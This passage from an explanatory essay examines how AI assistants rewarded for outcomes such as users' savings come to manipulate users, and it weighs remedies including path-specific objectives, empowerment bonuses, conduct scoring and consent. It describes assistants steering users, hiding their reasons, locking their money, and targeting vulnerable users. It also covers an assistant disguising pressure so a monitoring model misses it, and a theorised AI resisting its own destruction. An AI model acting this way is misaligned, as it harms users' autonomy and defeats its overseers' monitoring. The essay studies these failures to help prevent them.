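The same researchers analyzed more than 500,000 rated conversations and found, as noted earlier, that users approve of risky conversations until they act on them. Approval fell below average when the conversation showed that a user had acted on a distorted value judgment or sent a message that didn't reflect their values. Some of these users wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition.

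The fall in ratings shows that some people regret what they did with Claude's help, which gives some support for asking people later instead of immediately. It doesn't show how often a later survey would reverse an earlier thumbs-up, because the researchers identified harm partly from expressions of regret, and people who express regret can be expected to give poor ratings. The researchers also compared different conversations instead of asking the same people before and after they had acted.

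Users who had adopted false beliefs were an exception. Even when they appeared to have acted on those beliefs, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators, they rated the conversations more favourably than average. Most said they still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. In a follow-up survey, these conversations would have counted as successes.

If Dana's assistant convinced her that visiting her parent would ruin her finances, she too might stay home and be grateful for the warning.

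The study also tested a standard model of the kind used to score replies during training. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out replies that take over a user's judgment, generated up to 32 replies to each, and kept the one the model scored highest. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share that took over the user's judgment. Although the scoring model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, its scores gave Claude little incentive to return decisions to users.

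The automated grader sometimes graded similar-looking replies differently, so the real effect could differ somewhat. The prompts were also artificial. Still, the experiment directly tests what a training signal favours, which the ratings from ordinary use can't do.

The share of rated conversations with at least moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say whether this came from changes in Claude, in its users or in who left ratings. The study covers only one company's assistant.

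One remedy the paper suggests is training on users' long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction. This could reduce the approval-seeking replies the paper describes. But it could also reward the assistant for making users' decisions for them, unless the outcome measure captured whether users had decided by their own values.

### A trial that could settle more of it

In a direct experiment, researchers would train two copies of an assistant, rewarding one for users' later savings and the other for the accuracy and balance of its advice. They would then randomly assign new users to a copy. Because higher savings alone wouldn't show whether an assistant had steered or overridden users' choices, they would also record which options each copy mentioned, which accounts it locked, and whether it acted before asking.

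The most informative cases would be those where saving was the wrong choice for the user. Before users spoke to an assistant, the researchers could ask them to describe a planned purchase and explain why it mattered. If the savings-trained copy talked users out of purchases that an independent adviser considered clearly worthwhile, that would be evidence of steering.

If steering raised each person's chance of saving from 0.5 to 0.8, such a trial would need about 36 people per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If steering raised that chance only to 0.55, the trial would need about 1,560 people per copy.

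Targeted steering would be far harder to detect. If the assistant pressed only 2% of users and raised their chance of saving to 0.8, the average across all users would rise from 0.5 to 0.506. Detecting that difference would take roughly 109,000 people per copy. Recruiting only from the vulnerable 2% would bring the number back to 36, but researchers try to keep such people out of these experiments. Sabour and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition.

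## Constraints that protect users' autonomy

An assistant that pressures only 2% of its users would be hard to detect, so a developer would do better to train one that earns no extra reward by pressuring anyone. The developer could exclude from the reward any gain that comes from influencing the user's choices. A developer could also reward the assistant for keeping the user's options open, or score its conduct regardless of the outcome.

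### Leaving the user's choice out of the reward

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. There may be no defensible ranking of those beliefs, and building one into a machine might be wrong even if there were. Dana's choice between a flight and a deposit also fits the definition. Judging the two results by her savings balance puts them in the wrong order, and a few sentences about the fare can change what she does.

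Farquhar and colleagues don't look for a better reward for the delicate part. They train the agent only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through it. To score an action $a$, the developer keeps its effects by every other route but replaces the delicate state $Z$ with the value it would have had under some default action $\bar a$:

$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\right]$$

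$U$ is the total reward. The substituted value is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent can't raise its score by changing $Z$, and it has no instrumental control incentive on it. This is a *path-specific objective*. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the substitute:

| Baseline | What replaces the real delicate state | For Dana's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Its likely value if a trusted policy had been acting | Her chance of saving after balanced information, 0.5 |
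| State baseline | What a simple rule predicts from its earlier values | Her usual rate of saving, adjusted for the time of year |
| Fixed state | Its value at the start | Whatever she did before she installed the app |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of what would have happened. Experiments alone can't identify these effects over more than one step, so a developer has to add assumptions. A control group that got balanced information would show how often users like Dana save, but not what Dana would have done after forty different conversations.

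In one example, a robot earns more if it reaches an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the robot can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short route. Under a path-specific objective with a fixed baseline, the developer scores every plan as though the person were still standing there. Pushing then gains nothing, so the robot takes the long route and earns 1.

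If the person ends up in the river by accident, the robot takes the short way and earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues often want this flexibility, because the agent adapts to what has happened but has no incentive to cause it. However, the robot has no incentive to pull the person out either. Similarly, if an advert has frightened Dana into saving every penny, an assistant trained this way earns no reward for reassuring her.

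### What is left for Dana's assistant to gain

The effect on Dana's assistant depends on what the developer treats as delicate. The baseline here is what she would believe or choose after balanced information:

| Treated as delicate | Informs her evenly | Steers her | Restricts her options | Takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.0 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 9.94 |
| Her beliefs | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 9.94 |
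| Her choice | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.94 |

With her choice fixed at 50/50, steering and restricting score no better than informing. Taking over still scores 9.94, because the assistant's own transfers reach the record without depending on her choice. A locked account also bypasses her choice if moving money into it counts as saving. So the developer also has to limit what the assistant may do with her money. Requiring her approval before each transfer would help, but the assistant could steer that choice too, so the developer would also have to treat her approval as delicate.

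The assistant also no longer gains anything from honest advice. In the example with the strict check, Dana always spends if she gets no advice. If the developer fixes her choice at spending, the assistant gets a reward of 4 whatever it says. It no longer gains 3.6 from the strict check, but it also no longer gains 1.2 from giving full information, which would make Dana 0.8 better off.

This is a serious drawback for a proposal meant to learn from outcomes. When the savings record depends only on Dana's choice, holding that choice fixed makes the reward constant, so the assistant cannot learn how to talk to her from six months of data about her balance. It could still learn to find a better interest rate for money she has already decided to save, but it would have to learn to give good advice from some other signal, such as the accuracy of what it says.

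### When steering happens without a reward for it

Informing and steering both score 7.0, so training no longer favours steering, but it also does nothing to stop a chatbot that already flatters users. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be *stable*, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people are already exposed to many different influences, but they acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

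Another part of the reward can cause steering as a side effect. Suppose the developer of Dana's assistant gives a small bonus for short replies. "The flight would take most of your spare money" is shorter than a reply that also covers her reasons for going, so the assistant learns to leave her reasons out. It would do this even if her choice had no effect on its reward.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. Simulated users become more interested in whatever topics they see, so the recommender changes their preferences even when it has no incentive to. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as something a recommender may fairly earn. The simulation's outer loop then copied the recommenders that would have done best if they hadn't changed anyone's preferences.

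Preferences drifted more slowly with all three baselines than without the change, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Some drift remained because users grew to like what they saw, even when recommendations were random, and an accurate recommender kept showing them the same topics. Swapping recommenders between groups of users, the remedy that Krueger and colleagues had tried, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it.

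If Dana talks every day to a savings assistant about saving, she may become thriftier even if the assistant's reward doesn't depend on her preferences.

Treating only preferences as delicate would also leave most of Dana's problem unsolved. If the developer scores the assistant as though her preferences had never changed, the assistant earns only 42 over six months for making her thrifty, instead of 57, but it still earns 52.8 for steering. Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

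### Measuring what a person can do

A path-specific objective gives an assistant no reason to protect a user's options. *Empowerment* is a measure that could. It captures how much a person's actions determine what happens next, as the channel capacity between the two:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

$A$ is what the person does in situation $s$, and $S'$ is the situation that results. $I$ is their *mutual information*, or how much you learn about one from knowing the other, in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose $A$.

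Suppose Dana can put her spare money into savings, a flight, a laptop this week or a course next term, and whichever she picks reliably happens. Four distinguishable results give her $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the assistant moves the money into an account that takes 30 days to pay out, only saving and the course remain, which gives her 1 bit. If it also mixes up those two requests 11% of the time, she has about half a bit.

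An assistant can increase someone's empowerment without knowing what they want. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors, A to D. If the robot guesses where a person is going, it may open B when the person wants C. When it tries to increase empowerment instead, it opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person doesn't fit through it, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

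Du and colleagues simulated a person in a grid, surrounded by blocks too heavy to move. An assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. They ran 100 trials with random goals:

| What the assistant went by | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Two possible goals, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Two possible goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
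| Every space as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that guessed the person's goal sometimes put a block on the real one. The simulated person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue, and both got stuck. The empowerment assistant avoided this but took longer. Du and colleagues also had people land a simulated spacecraft, and found that an easier-to-compute proxy for empowerment, based on how widely the craft's possible end states varied, increased their success.

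### Steering that leaves every option open

Someone landing a spacecraft mostly needs control of it, but Dana can have full control of her money and still have a misleading picture of the fare. Du and colleagues add a multiple of the person's empowerment to whatever else the agent gets rewarded for. If Dana's developer adds 2 points per bit to the savings reward, the scores become:

| What the assistant does | Savings reward | Dana's bits | Total |
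|---|---|---|---|
| Informs her evenly | 7.0 | 2 | 11.0 |
| Steers her | 8.8 | 2 | 12.8 |
| Restricts her options | 9.7 | 1 | 11.7 |
| Takes over | 9.94 | 0 | 9.94 |

The bonus makes restriction and takeover unattractive, but steering now scores highest. It beats informing by 1.8 however large the bonus is, because the bonus is based on channel capacity, which depends on the options Dana has, and steering only changes which one she chooses.

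Measuring choice in bits also gives every result equal weight. If the assistant took away the flight but offered a choice between two savings accounts, Dana would still have four distinguishable results, or 2 bits.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) define *effective empowerment* as the mutual information between a person's actions and later situations under the person's actual behaviour, instead of the highest value that any behaviour could give. The method outperformed earlier ones on synthetic tests and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The researchers also prove that maximizing effective empowerment guarantees a minimum for how well the person does on average. The proof assumes that people choose sensibly but with some noise, that they could eventually reach any situation, and that their goals are spread evenly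 over all situations, which Dana's are not.

Steering lowers effective empowerment. If the measure counts only whether Dana saves or spends, and the assistant considers each equally likely, her choice carries 1 bit. Steering that raises her chance of saving to 0.8 reduces this to 0.72 bits. A bonus of about 6.5 points per bit would then be enough to make even-handed information the best policy.

But honest advice also reduces the bonus. If good evidence convinces Dana that she should probably save, and her chance of saving rises to 0.8, the entropy of her choice also drops to 0.72 bits. The assistant would earn the largest bonus by keeping her undecided.

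### Counting goals instead of results

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power as the ability to reach many possible goals. Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives a similar measure from a list of axioms. With the exponent they favour, a person's power is

$$\log_2 \sum_g C_g^2$$

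where $C_g$ is roughly the chance that the person would attain goal $g$ if they had it, with a discount for delay. If Dana can be sure of attaining any of $k$ goals, she has $\log_2 k$ bits. Squaring the chances favours reliability, so two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give none.

False beliefs can lower a person's power on this measure. If saving and flying are both certain for Dana whenever she wants them, she has 1 bit. If the assistant convinces her that she can't afford the flight, so that she would go only 60% of the time even when she wanted to, the sum is $1 + 0.36$ and she has 0.44 bits. But the measure considers each goal she might have, so it doesn't depend on which goal she actually has. An assistant could therefore make her thrifty without reducing her power. That matters less for the AI that Heitzig and Potham mainly analyse, whose only aim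 is human power, than for one that also earns a reward for savings.

They also allow for people who do worse with more options. Suppose Dana is choosing a savings account and is seven times as likely to pick the one she wants as any one of the others. She has 0.61 bits with two accounts and 1.03 with six, but only 0.54 with twenty, because she so often picks the wrong one. An assistant that maximized channel capacity would show her all twenty.

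However, mistakes aren't the only reason people want fewer options. Dana might choose well today and still ask the assistant to lock her money away until December, because she doesn't trust the mood she will be in next month. In the table with 2 points per bit, locking the money away scores 11.7, while leaving it accessible and steering her scores 12.8, so the assistant has a reason to talk her out of the lock.

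Heitzig and Potham's version does better here, as long as its list of possible goals includes having the money locked. It would ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible but would eventually obey, because otherwise she couldn't achieve that goal. In their example, where people press the wrong button 10% of the time, it asks once.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI would probably let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because losing its help for good would reduce people's power. They also acknowledge that it might mislead people about each other. Suppose Dana and her brother would each pay into a fund for their parent's care only if they expected the other to pay. If neither is planning to, the assistant could increase the power of both by telling each that the other will pay. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the AI for any gap between what people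 believe about others and what the AI predicts. All of this comes from theory and very small models.

### Other people's options

Raising one person's empowerment can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help only the user, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had moved at random.

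Assistants that maximized the user's empowerment left the bystander worse off in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on their abilities. Assistants that inferred and served the user's goal left the bystander worse off in 49% to 96%. The 96% rate came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues think these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. Empowerment assistants with the same ability had the 27% rate, perhaps because their calculations already included random movement by the bystander.

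Some assistants did harm just by not helping. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant had no reason to move the box.

Dana could have a similar conflict if she shares an account with her brother. An assistant that keeps her options open might hold back money he needs for his own trip.

Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less. Heitzig and Potham's measure goes further in protecting people with few options. In their 2025 version, taking away someone's last choice between two things counts as a loss that no gain to one other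 person could make up for. A developer who adopts such a rule is deciding how much a paying user should give up for someone who doesn't use the app.

### Scoring the assistant's conduct

Measuring empowerment requires a model of what people could do. Scoring replies requires only something that can read them. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, gave replies in emotional-support conversations the score

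$$U = \text{autonomy} - \text{dependency} - 1.25 \times \text{coercion} + 0.35 \times \text{supportiveness}$$

Four small models rated each quality from 1 to 5. The system also estimated how vulnerable the user was and wrote one reply with less randomness the more vulnerable they seemed. It then chose the best-scoring of five replies. For comparison, Manir and Oates trained another version of the model to prefer high-scoring replies. The table shows average results on 200 invented conversations:

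| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trained on the score | Best of five replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3.79 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Dependency | 2.33 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Coercion | 2.05 | 1.93 | 1.89 |
| Supportiveness | 3.62 | 3.61 | 3.62 |
| Combined score | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

The combined score rose by 0.25, but autonomy barely changed. About four fifths of the gain came from lower coercion. That reduction may still be valuable, since coercive replies are a large part of what people object to. But the same four models chose the replies and graded them, so some of the gain may come from replies that suit those models' quirks. One person compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the new system's reply in 14. Random choice would favor the new system in at least 14 pairs 27% of the time.

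The cautious reply's contribution is unclear. The system picked it only 17% of the time, yet removing it reduced the combined score to 0.03, below that of ordinary fine-tuning. This result is hard to explain, because picking the best of the remaining replies by this score should do no worse than not picking at all.

The formula also has no term for whether the advice is right. Suppose Dana is about to send her rent money to a fraudster. An urgent warning might score 3 for autonomy, 2 for dependency, 3 for coercion and 5 for supportiveness, which gives −1.0. A mild reply that asks how she feels about the payment might score 4, 2, 1 and 3 on the same measures, which gives 1.8, so the system would send the mild reply.

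Estimating users' vulnerability makes the assistant more careful here, but combined with a reward for users' savings, the estimate could help the assistant pick out which users to steer, as Williams and colleagues' trained model did.

### Rules that developers have written

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules for how their models should treat users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the *Model Spec* as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October version of the *Model Spec* (2025) commits OpenAI not to let its models be used for manipulation or "undermining human autonomy". When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it wrote that its models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid "steering users with an agenda".

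According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, an earlier version also forbade steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting key perspectives. For example, an answer about climate policy should include both economic and environmental arguments. This rule would forbid the one-sided warning about Dana's fare, which a ban on false statements alone would allow.

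In January, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that Anthropic was moving away from training Claude to follow a simple list of rules. In Claude's new constitution, Anthropic writes that it generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules because judgment can adapt to new situations, though it concedes that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. It thinks clear rules make most sense when errors are severe, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would create incentives for manipulation.

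A strict rule against urging users to save would stop the assistant from telling Dana that her rent is due tomorrow. An assistant using its own judgment could give that warning, but rewarding it for outcomes also trains that judgment. Williams and colleagues' models often produced reasoning that supported whatever behaviour they had been rewarded for in training. By Anthropic's criteria, then, an assistant trained to raise savings seems to need firmer rules than one trained only on the quality of its advice.

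Neither kind of document guarantees the behaviour it describes. Anthropic says the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training, but that Claude's outputs might not always match it. If training also rewards savings, a rule protects Dana only as far as training or monitoring enforces it.

### Who decides what counts as a violation

A developer who writes "don't undermine autonomy" still has to decide whether a default that moves Dana's spare money into savings breaks the rule. *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, criticizes Anthropic for leaving its ethical terms undefined and recommends anchoring them in human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That would give outsiders a standard that Anthropic didn't write. It probably wouldn't settle whether an assistant may mention Dana's overdraft from last year, so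 someone would still have to work out how the standard applies to ordinary conversations.

Manir and Oates chose how much weight each quality gets in their system. They suggest that later work could learn the weights from people's preferences or from the long-term outcomes of conversations. Learning from long-term outcomes could bring back the original problem, because if users whose assistants pressured them ended up with more savings, the system would learn to penalize coercion less.

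An assistant can also keep steering while scoring well on conduct. Suppose the developer takes off 2 points whenever a model that reads the conversation detects pressure. Blunt steering now earns 6.8, less than the 7.0 for informing. But the assistant could ask, "How would you feel if the boiler broke while you were away? It's entirely up to you." If that raises Dana's chance of saving to 0.7 and the model detects no pressure, the assistant earns 8.2. The penalty makes the steering gentler, which is some improvement, but also harder to notice.

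The strict check is even harder to detect because no single conversation contains anything wrong, so the developer needs a rule limiting how often good purchases may fail it. An auditor could enforce that rule with the test that uses purchases already known to be good. An assistant that fails half of them has about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten in a row. If the assistant used the strict check on just 2% of users, and the auditor posed as a new, randomly chosen user each time, the auditor would need about 300 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

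## Consent to being steered

A rule against pressuring users also stops an assistant from pressuring people who want to be pressured. Some people pay a trainer to shout at them, and Dana might like her assistant to nag her about money. If she agrees to be steered, much of the objection seems to disappear, and the developer no longer has to decide for her which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### What valid consent needs

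In medicine and research, consent is usually valid only if the person has *information* about what they are agreeing to, has the *capacity* to understand and weigh it, agrees *voluntarily*, and can *withdraw* later.

Information is probably the hardest of these requirements for a trained assistant to meet. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, an informed decision requires knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and the AI system's possible effects on the person's behaviour. A developer can tell Dana that it rewarded the assistant for her savings, but it may not know which ways of influencing her the assistant learned. Asking the assistant may not help, since Williams and colleagues' models often produced justifications for whatever behaviour training had rewarded.

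But patients can validly consent to drugs that nobody fully understands if trials have measured what the drugs do. A developer could likewise tell Dana that the assistant raises users' chance of saving from 50% to 80%, and that many users later miss what they gave up. She could then make a sensible decision without knowing how the assistant persuades people.

Averages can hide targeting, though. If the assistant steers only the vulnerable 2% of users and raises their chance of saving by 30 percentage points, the average rise across all users is 0.6 points. One of those vulnerable users would see only the average and agree to what looks like a negligible influence.

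The capacity to consent can change within a day. Dana may be able to weigh the offer on a Sunday afternoon but not at two in the morning, just after opening a letter about her overdraft. And her agreement isn't voluntary if refusing would do her too much harm, for instance because her bank's app won't show her balance until she accepts.

A developer can easily let users withdraw consent, but they may do so too late to undo the effects of steering. If Dana turns steering off, she keeps whatever beliefs it gave her, and if it made her thrifty, she won't want to turn it off. The developer could make consent expire and give her a month of balanced information before she decides whether to renew it. That would give momentary pressure time to wear off, but it wouldn't restore her old preferences.

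### Agreeing to a goal, a method or an intervention

What Dana's consent permits depends on what she agreed to:

| What she agrees to | Example | What the assistant still decides |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | "Help me save $3,000 by December" | How to influence her, and when |
| A method | "You may remind me of past overdrafts" | When to do it, and what else to mention |
| A particular intervention | "Yes, lock this $200 until December" | Almost nothing |

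Someone who asks a friend to help them quit smoking hasn't agreed to let the friend lie about their scan results. Training on an outcome reward favours whatever methods work, whether or not the user has agreed to them. If Dana has agreed only to the goal, nearly all the steering in her example happens without her consent.

An assistant can't get consent for hidden influence by asking before every intervention, because asking reveals the influence. Suppose Dana is deciding whether to fly out to visit her parent, and the assistant asks, "May I leave out your reasons for visiting your parent, so that the flight seems less attractive?" The question reminds Dana of the reasons the assistant wanted to leave out.

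Consent to hidden influence has to cover the method in advance. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language. It doesn't consider this manipulative if the system operates transparently and users make a free and informed choice to use it. A learner could agree to the technique once and then not notice the individual cues.

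The learner's agreement is easier to accept than Dana's would be, because a cue that teaches a word doesn't affect whether the learner wants to know the language. When the assistant hides Dana's reasons for flying, it interferes with a decision that was supposed to stay hers.

### Alice's two requests

A person's consent can also conflict with what they ask for later. In their work on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her become healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard this and help her order fast food. They think it may be unclear whether the assistant should follow her original preference or respect the present Alice's autonomy.

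Alice's later message places an order and tries to cancel her rule. The rule plainly covers the order, since she made it for occasions like this one. It is less clear whether the rule also prevents her from cancelling it. If it doesn't, she can drop it whenever she is hungry, but if it does, nothing she says can count as changing her mind and withdrawing it.

The best response depends on why she is asking. If she is hungry and will regret the meal tomorrow, refusing is the help she wanted. If her doctor has told her she no longer needs the diet, the reason for the rule is gone.

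The assistant may also have caused the user's change of mind. In Carroll and colleagues' example, an assistant learns to soothe Alice's worries about her health. She ends up endorsing its influence, although the earlier Alice might have found this horrifying. Any request she makes after this change is poor evidence of consent, because the assistant produced it.

An assistant rewarded for Alice's weight would have the opposite bias. It would gain by treating every request as a lapse, even one her doctor had approved.

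### Binding, waiting and overriding

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses tells his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release, so that he can hear the Sirens safely. A *Ulysses contract* is an agreement that binds someone against their own later requests. A *cooling-off period* only delays when a change of mind takes effect. A *standing right to override* lets the person reverse the earlier instruction at any time.

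| Arrangement | What happens when Alice asks for fast food | Which Alice it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Ulysses contract | The assistant refuses, even if she cancels the rule | The Alice who made the rule |
| Cooling-off period | It refuses tonight, but drops the rule if she still wants that tomorrow | The present Alice, if her new wish lasts |
| Standing right to override | It reminds her of the rule, then places the order | The present Alice |

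Dana's numbers give a rough idea of when each arrangement helps. Suppose she has asked her assistant to lock her savings until December, and later wants some of the money back to buy something. Saving is worth 10 to her, a good purchase 12 and a mistake 6. Let $m$ be the share of her requests that are mistakes. Suppose also that having to wait makes her drop 80% of the mistaken requests, but also 20% of the good ones, perhaps because a cheap fare sells out. Her expected own value is then

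$$\text{Ulysses contract: } 10$$

$$\text{cooling-off period: } (1-m)(0.8 \times 12 + 0.2 \times 10) + m(0.2 \times 6 + 0.8 \times 10) = 11.6 - 2.4m$$

$$\text{right to override: } 12 - 6m$$

The right to override is best if fewer than one in nine of her requests are mistakes, the cooling-off period is best if the share is between one in nine and two thirds, and the Ulysses contract is best only if it is more than two thirds. Without the cooling-off period, the threshold for binding her would be half as high, at one third, the same as it was for taking over.

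These thresholds would be lower for Alice if a single meal could put her in hospital. A delay also works much better against hunger than against persuasion, because she will still want the fast food tomorrow if the assistant has spent months soothing her worries.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

Knowing how Alice feels about her own craving would help her assistant. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) defines a *meta-preference* as a preference about another preference. For example, someone might enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves.

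Meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, are arguably more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat right now without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too. If Alice asks an assistant for fast food but still wishes she didn't want it, her request looks like a lapse, but if she no longer minds wanting it, she may have changed her mind.

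People can also have preferences about their future tastes. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also care how a change happens. Dana might be glad to become thriftier by learning about compound interest, but not by being frightened into it.

Ashton and Franklin argue that a recommender system must learn these meta-preferences to respect users' autonomy. They consider several earlier remedies unsatisfactory, including Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives, because some users welcome a change in what they like. A system that prevented every change could leave people with preferences they want to lose. Causal analysis can show that a system changes what people want, but not whether they welcome the change.

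They propose that a system able to predict how a recommendation would change a user should ask for consent first. Film classification is a little like this, though it warns viewers about a film's content rather than its effect on them. They also suggest telling users what the system thinks they like. Someone whose viewing history suggests a taste for 1970s musicals could say that this is wrong, and the system could treat that viewing as an anomaly.

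Dana's assistant might have to ask, "These stories about early retirement will probably make visiting your parent matter less to you. Do you want to read them?" I suspect most people would say no. But to ask this, the assistant has to predict how a story will change a particular person, which is much harder than predicting whether they will click on it.

The main objection, which Ashton and Franklin raise themselves, is that the system could change users' meta-preferences first and then get permission for the rest. They leave open how easy this would be. In the earlier example, making Dana thrifty in a month earned the assistant 57 over six months, compared with 52.8 for steering and 42 for balanced information. Suppose it now needs her permission, and first spends an extra month convincing her that disciplined people are admirable. It then earns

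$$7 + 7 + 4 \times 10 = 54$$

The consent requirement reduces the assistant's score by 3 points, but it still earns more by changing her preferences than by steering her. If convincing her took two extra months, the assistant would earn 51 points, which is less than it would earn by steering her but well above what it would earn by giving her balanced information.

Asking Dana about still higher levels of preference doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant can also influence any views she has about her meta-preferences, and any views about those views. It can't change a statement she wrote before she started using the assistant, but that statement will become outdated as her life changes.

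### When consent raises the reward

Consent becomes a target for the assistant if having it increases the reward. Suppose the developer forbids the assistant to restrict Dana's options unless she agrees. Without her agreement it gives her balanced information and earns 7.0 a month. With her agreement it earns 9.7. The rule creates a new path in the diagram:

$$D \to \text{consent} \to \text{options} \to \text{choice} \to \text{record} \to U$$

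The assistant's decision can now affect its reward through Dana's consent, so by Everitt and colleagues' criterion an instrumental control incentive on her consent is possible. In this example, getting her to agree raises the assistant's reward by 2.7 a month, or 16.2 over six months. If the assistant raises the share of users who agree from 20% to 60%, its average monthly reward rises from 7.54 to 8.62, while users' average own value falls from 10.82 to 10.46.

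The assistant therefore has a reason to ask for Dana's consent just after she has overspent, to describe the restriction as what responsible people choose, and to discourage her from cancelling. The developer required consent in order to control steering, but the assistant can meet that requirement by steering Dana towards agreeing.

It also has a reason to recommend the most binding arrangement. If a fifth of Dana's requests to unlock her savings are mistakes, the three arrangements compare as follows:

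| Arrangement | Dana's expected own value | Assistant's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ulysses contract | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Cooling-off period | 11.12 | 5.92 |
| Right to override | 10.8 | 4.0 |

The contract earns the assistant the most and is the worst of the three for her.

A developer could treat consent as delicate, in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, by scoring the assistant as though each user had given the answer they would probably give after reading a neutral description. The assistant would then have no incentive to talk Dana into a lock, or even to mention one that might help her. The offer would have to come from elsewhere, such as a screen whose content and timing the assistant can't control. Even then, Dana's answer could reflect months of conversations with the assistant.

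### Choosing the assistant's role

Anderson and colleagues take seriously the charge that their well-being mode would be paternalistic. They acknowledge that pushback can become coercive even when the assistant frames it as coaching. They answer that users choose the role, can overrule the assistant or leave the mode, and get short reasons when the assistant disagrees. They also want plain-language descriptions of when each role will challenge the user, how it handles uncertainty and what it does about risky requests. Providers would have to disclose what they optimize each mode for.

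These safeguards match the conditions for consent fairly well. Dana agrees to a broad method when she chooses a role, the assistant's reasons help her judge a particular intervention, and she can withdraw by switching roles. However, a reason can be accurate without explaining why the assistant said something. The assistant might bring up her overdraft because doing so led to deposits during training, and still truthfully cite her goal of saving more.

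The freedom to overrule the assistant also favours the present Alice. If she chose the coach, it would question her order, but she could overrule it or switch to the concierge, so the coach can't give her the binding refusal she originally asked for. That seems a sensible default, given how much an assistant might gain from binding people, but somebody with a gambling problem may reasonably want a refusal they can't overrule.

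Anderson and colleagues also want the mode to detect patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance or reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. The assistant could then slow the conversation down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wants it to take a different role. This would help people who chose the wrong role at the start. But if one role earned the assistant more reward than another, it would have an incentive to time the question for when the user was most likely to pick that role.

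They concede that letting people opt in doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface framing can still steer them. For example, "coach" sounds more attractive than "pressure me". They want these design choices audited, and an auditor could start by randomly varying the label each user sees. If 70% of users chose the role when it was labeled "coach" and 30% when it was labeled "pressure me", the label would determine the choice for at least 40% of users.

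### The EU rule on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The prohibition applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

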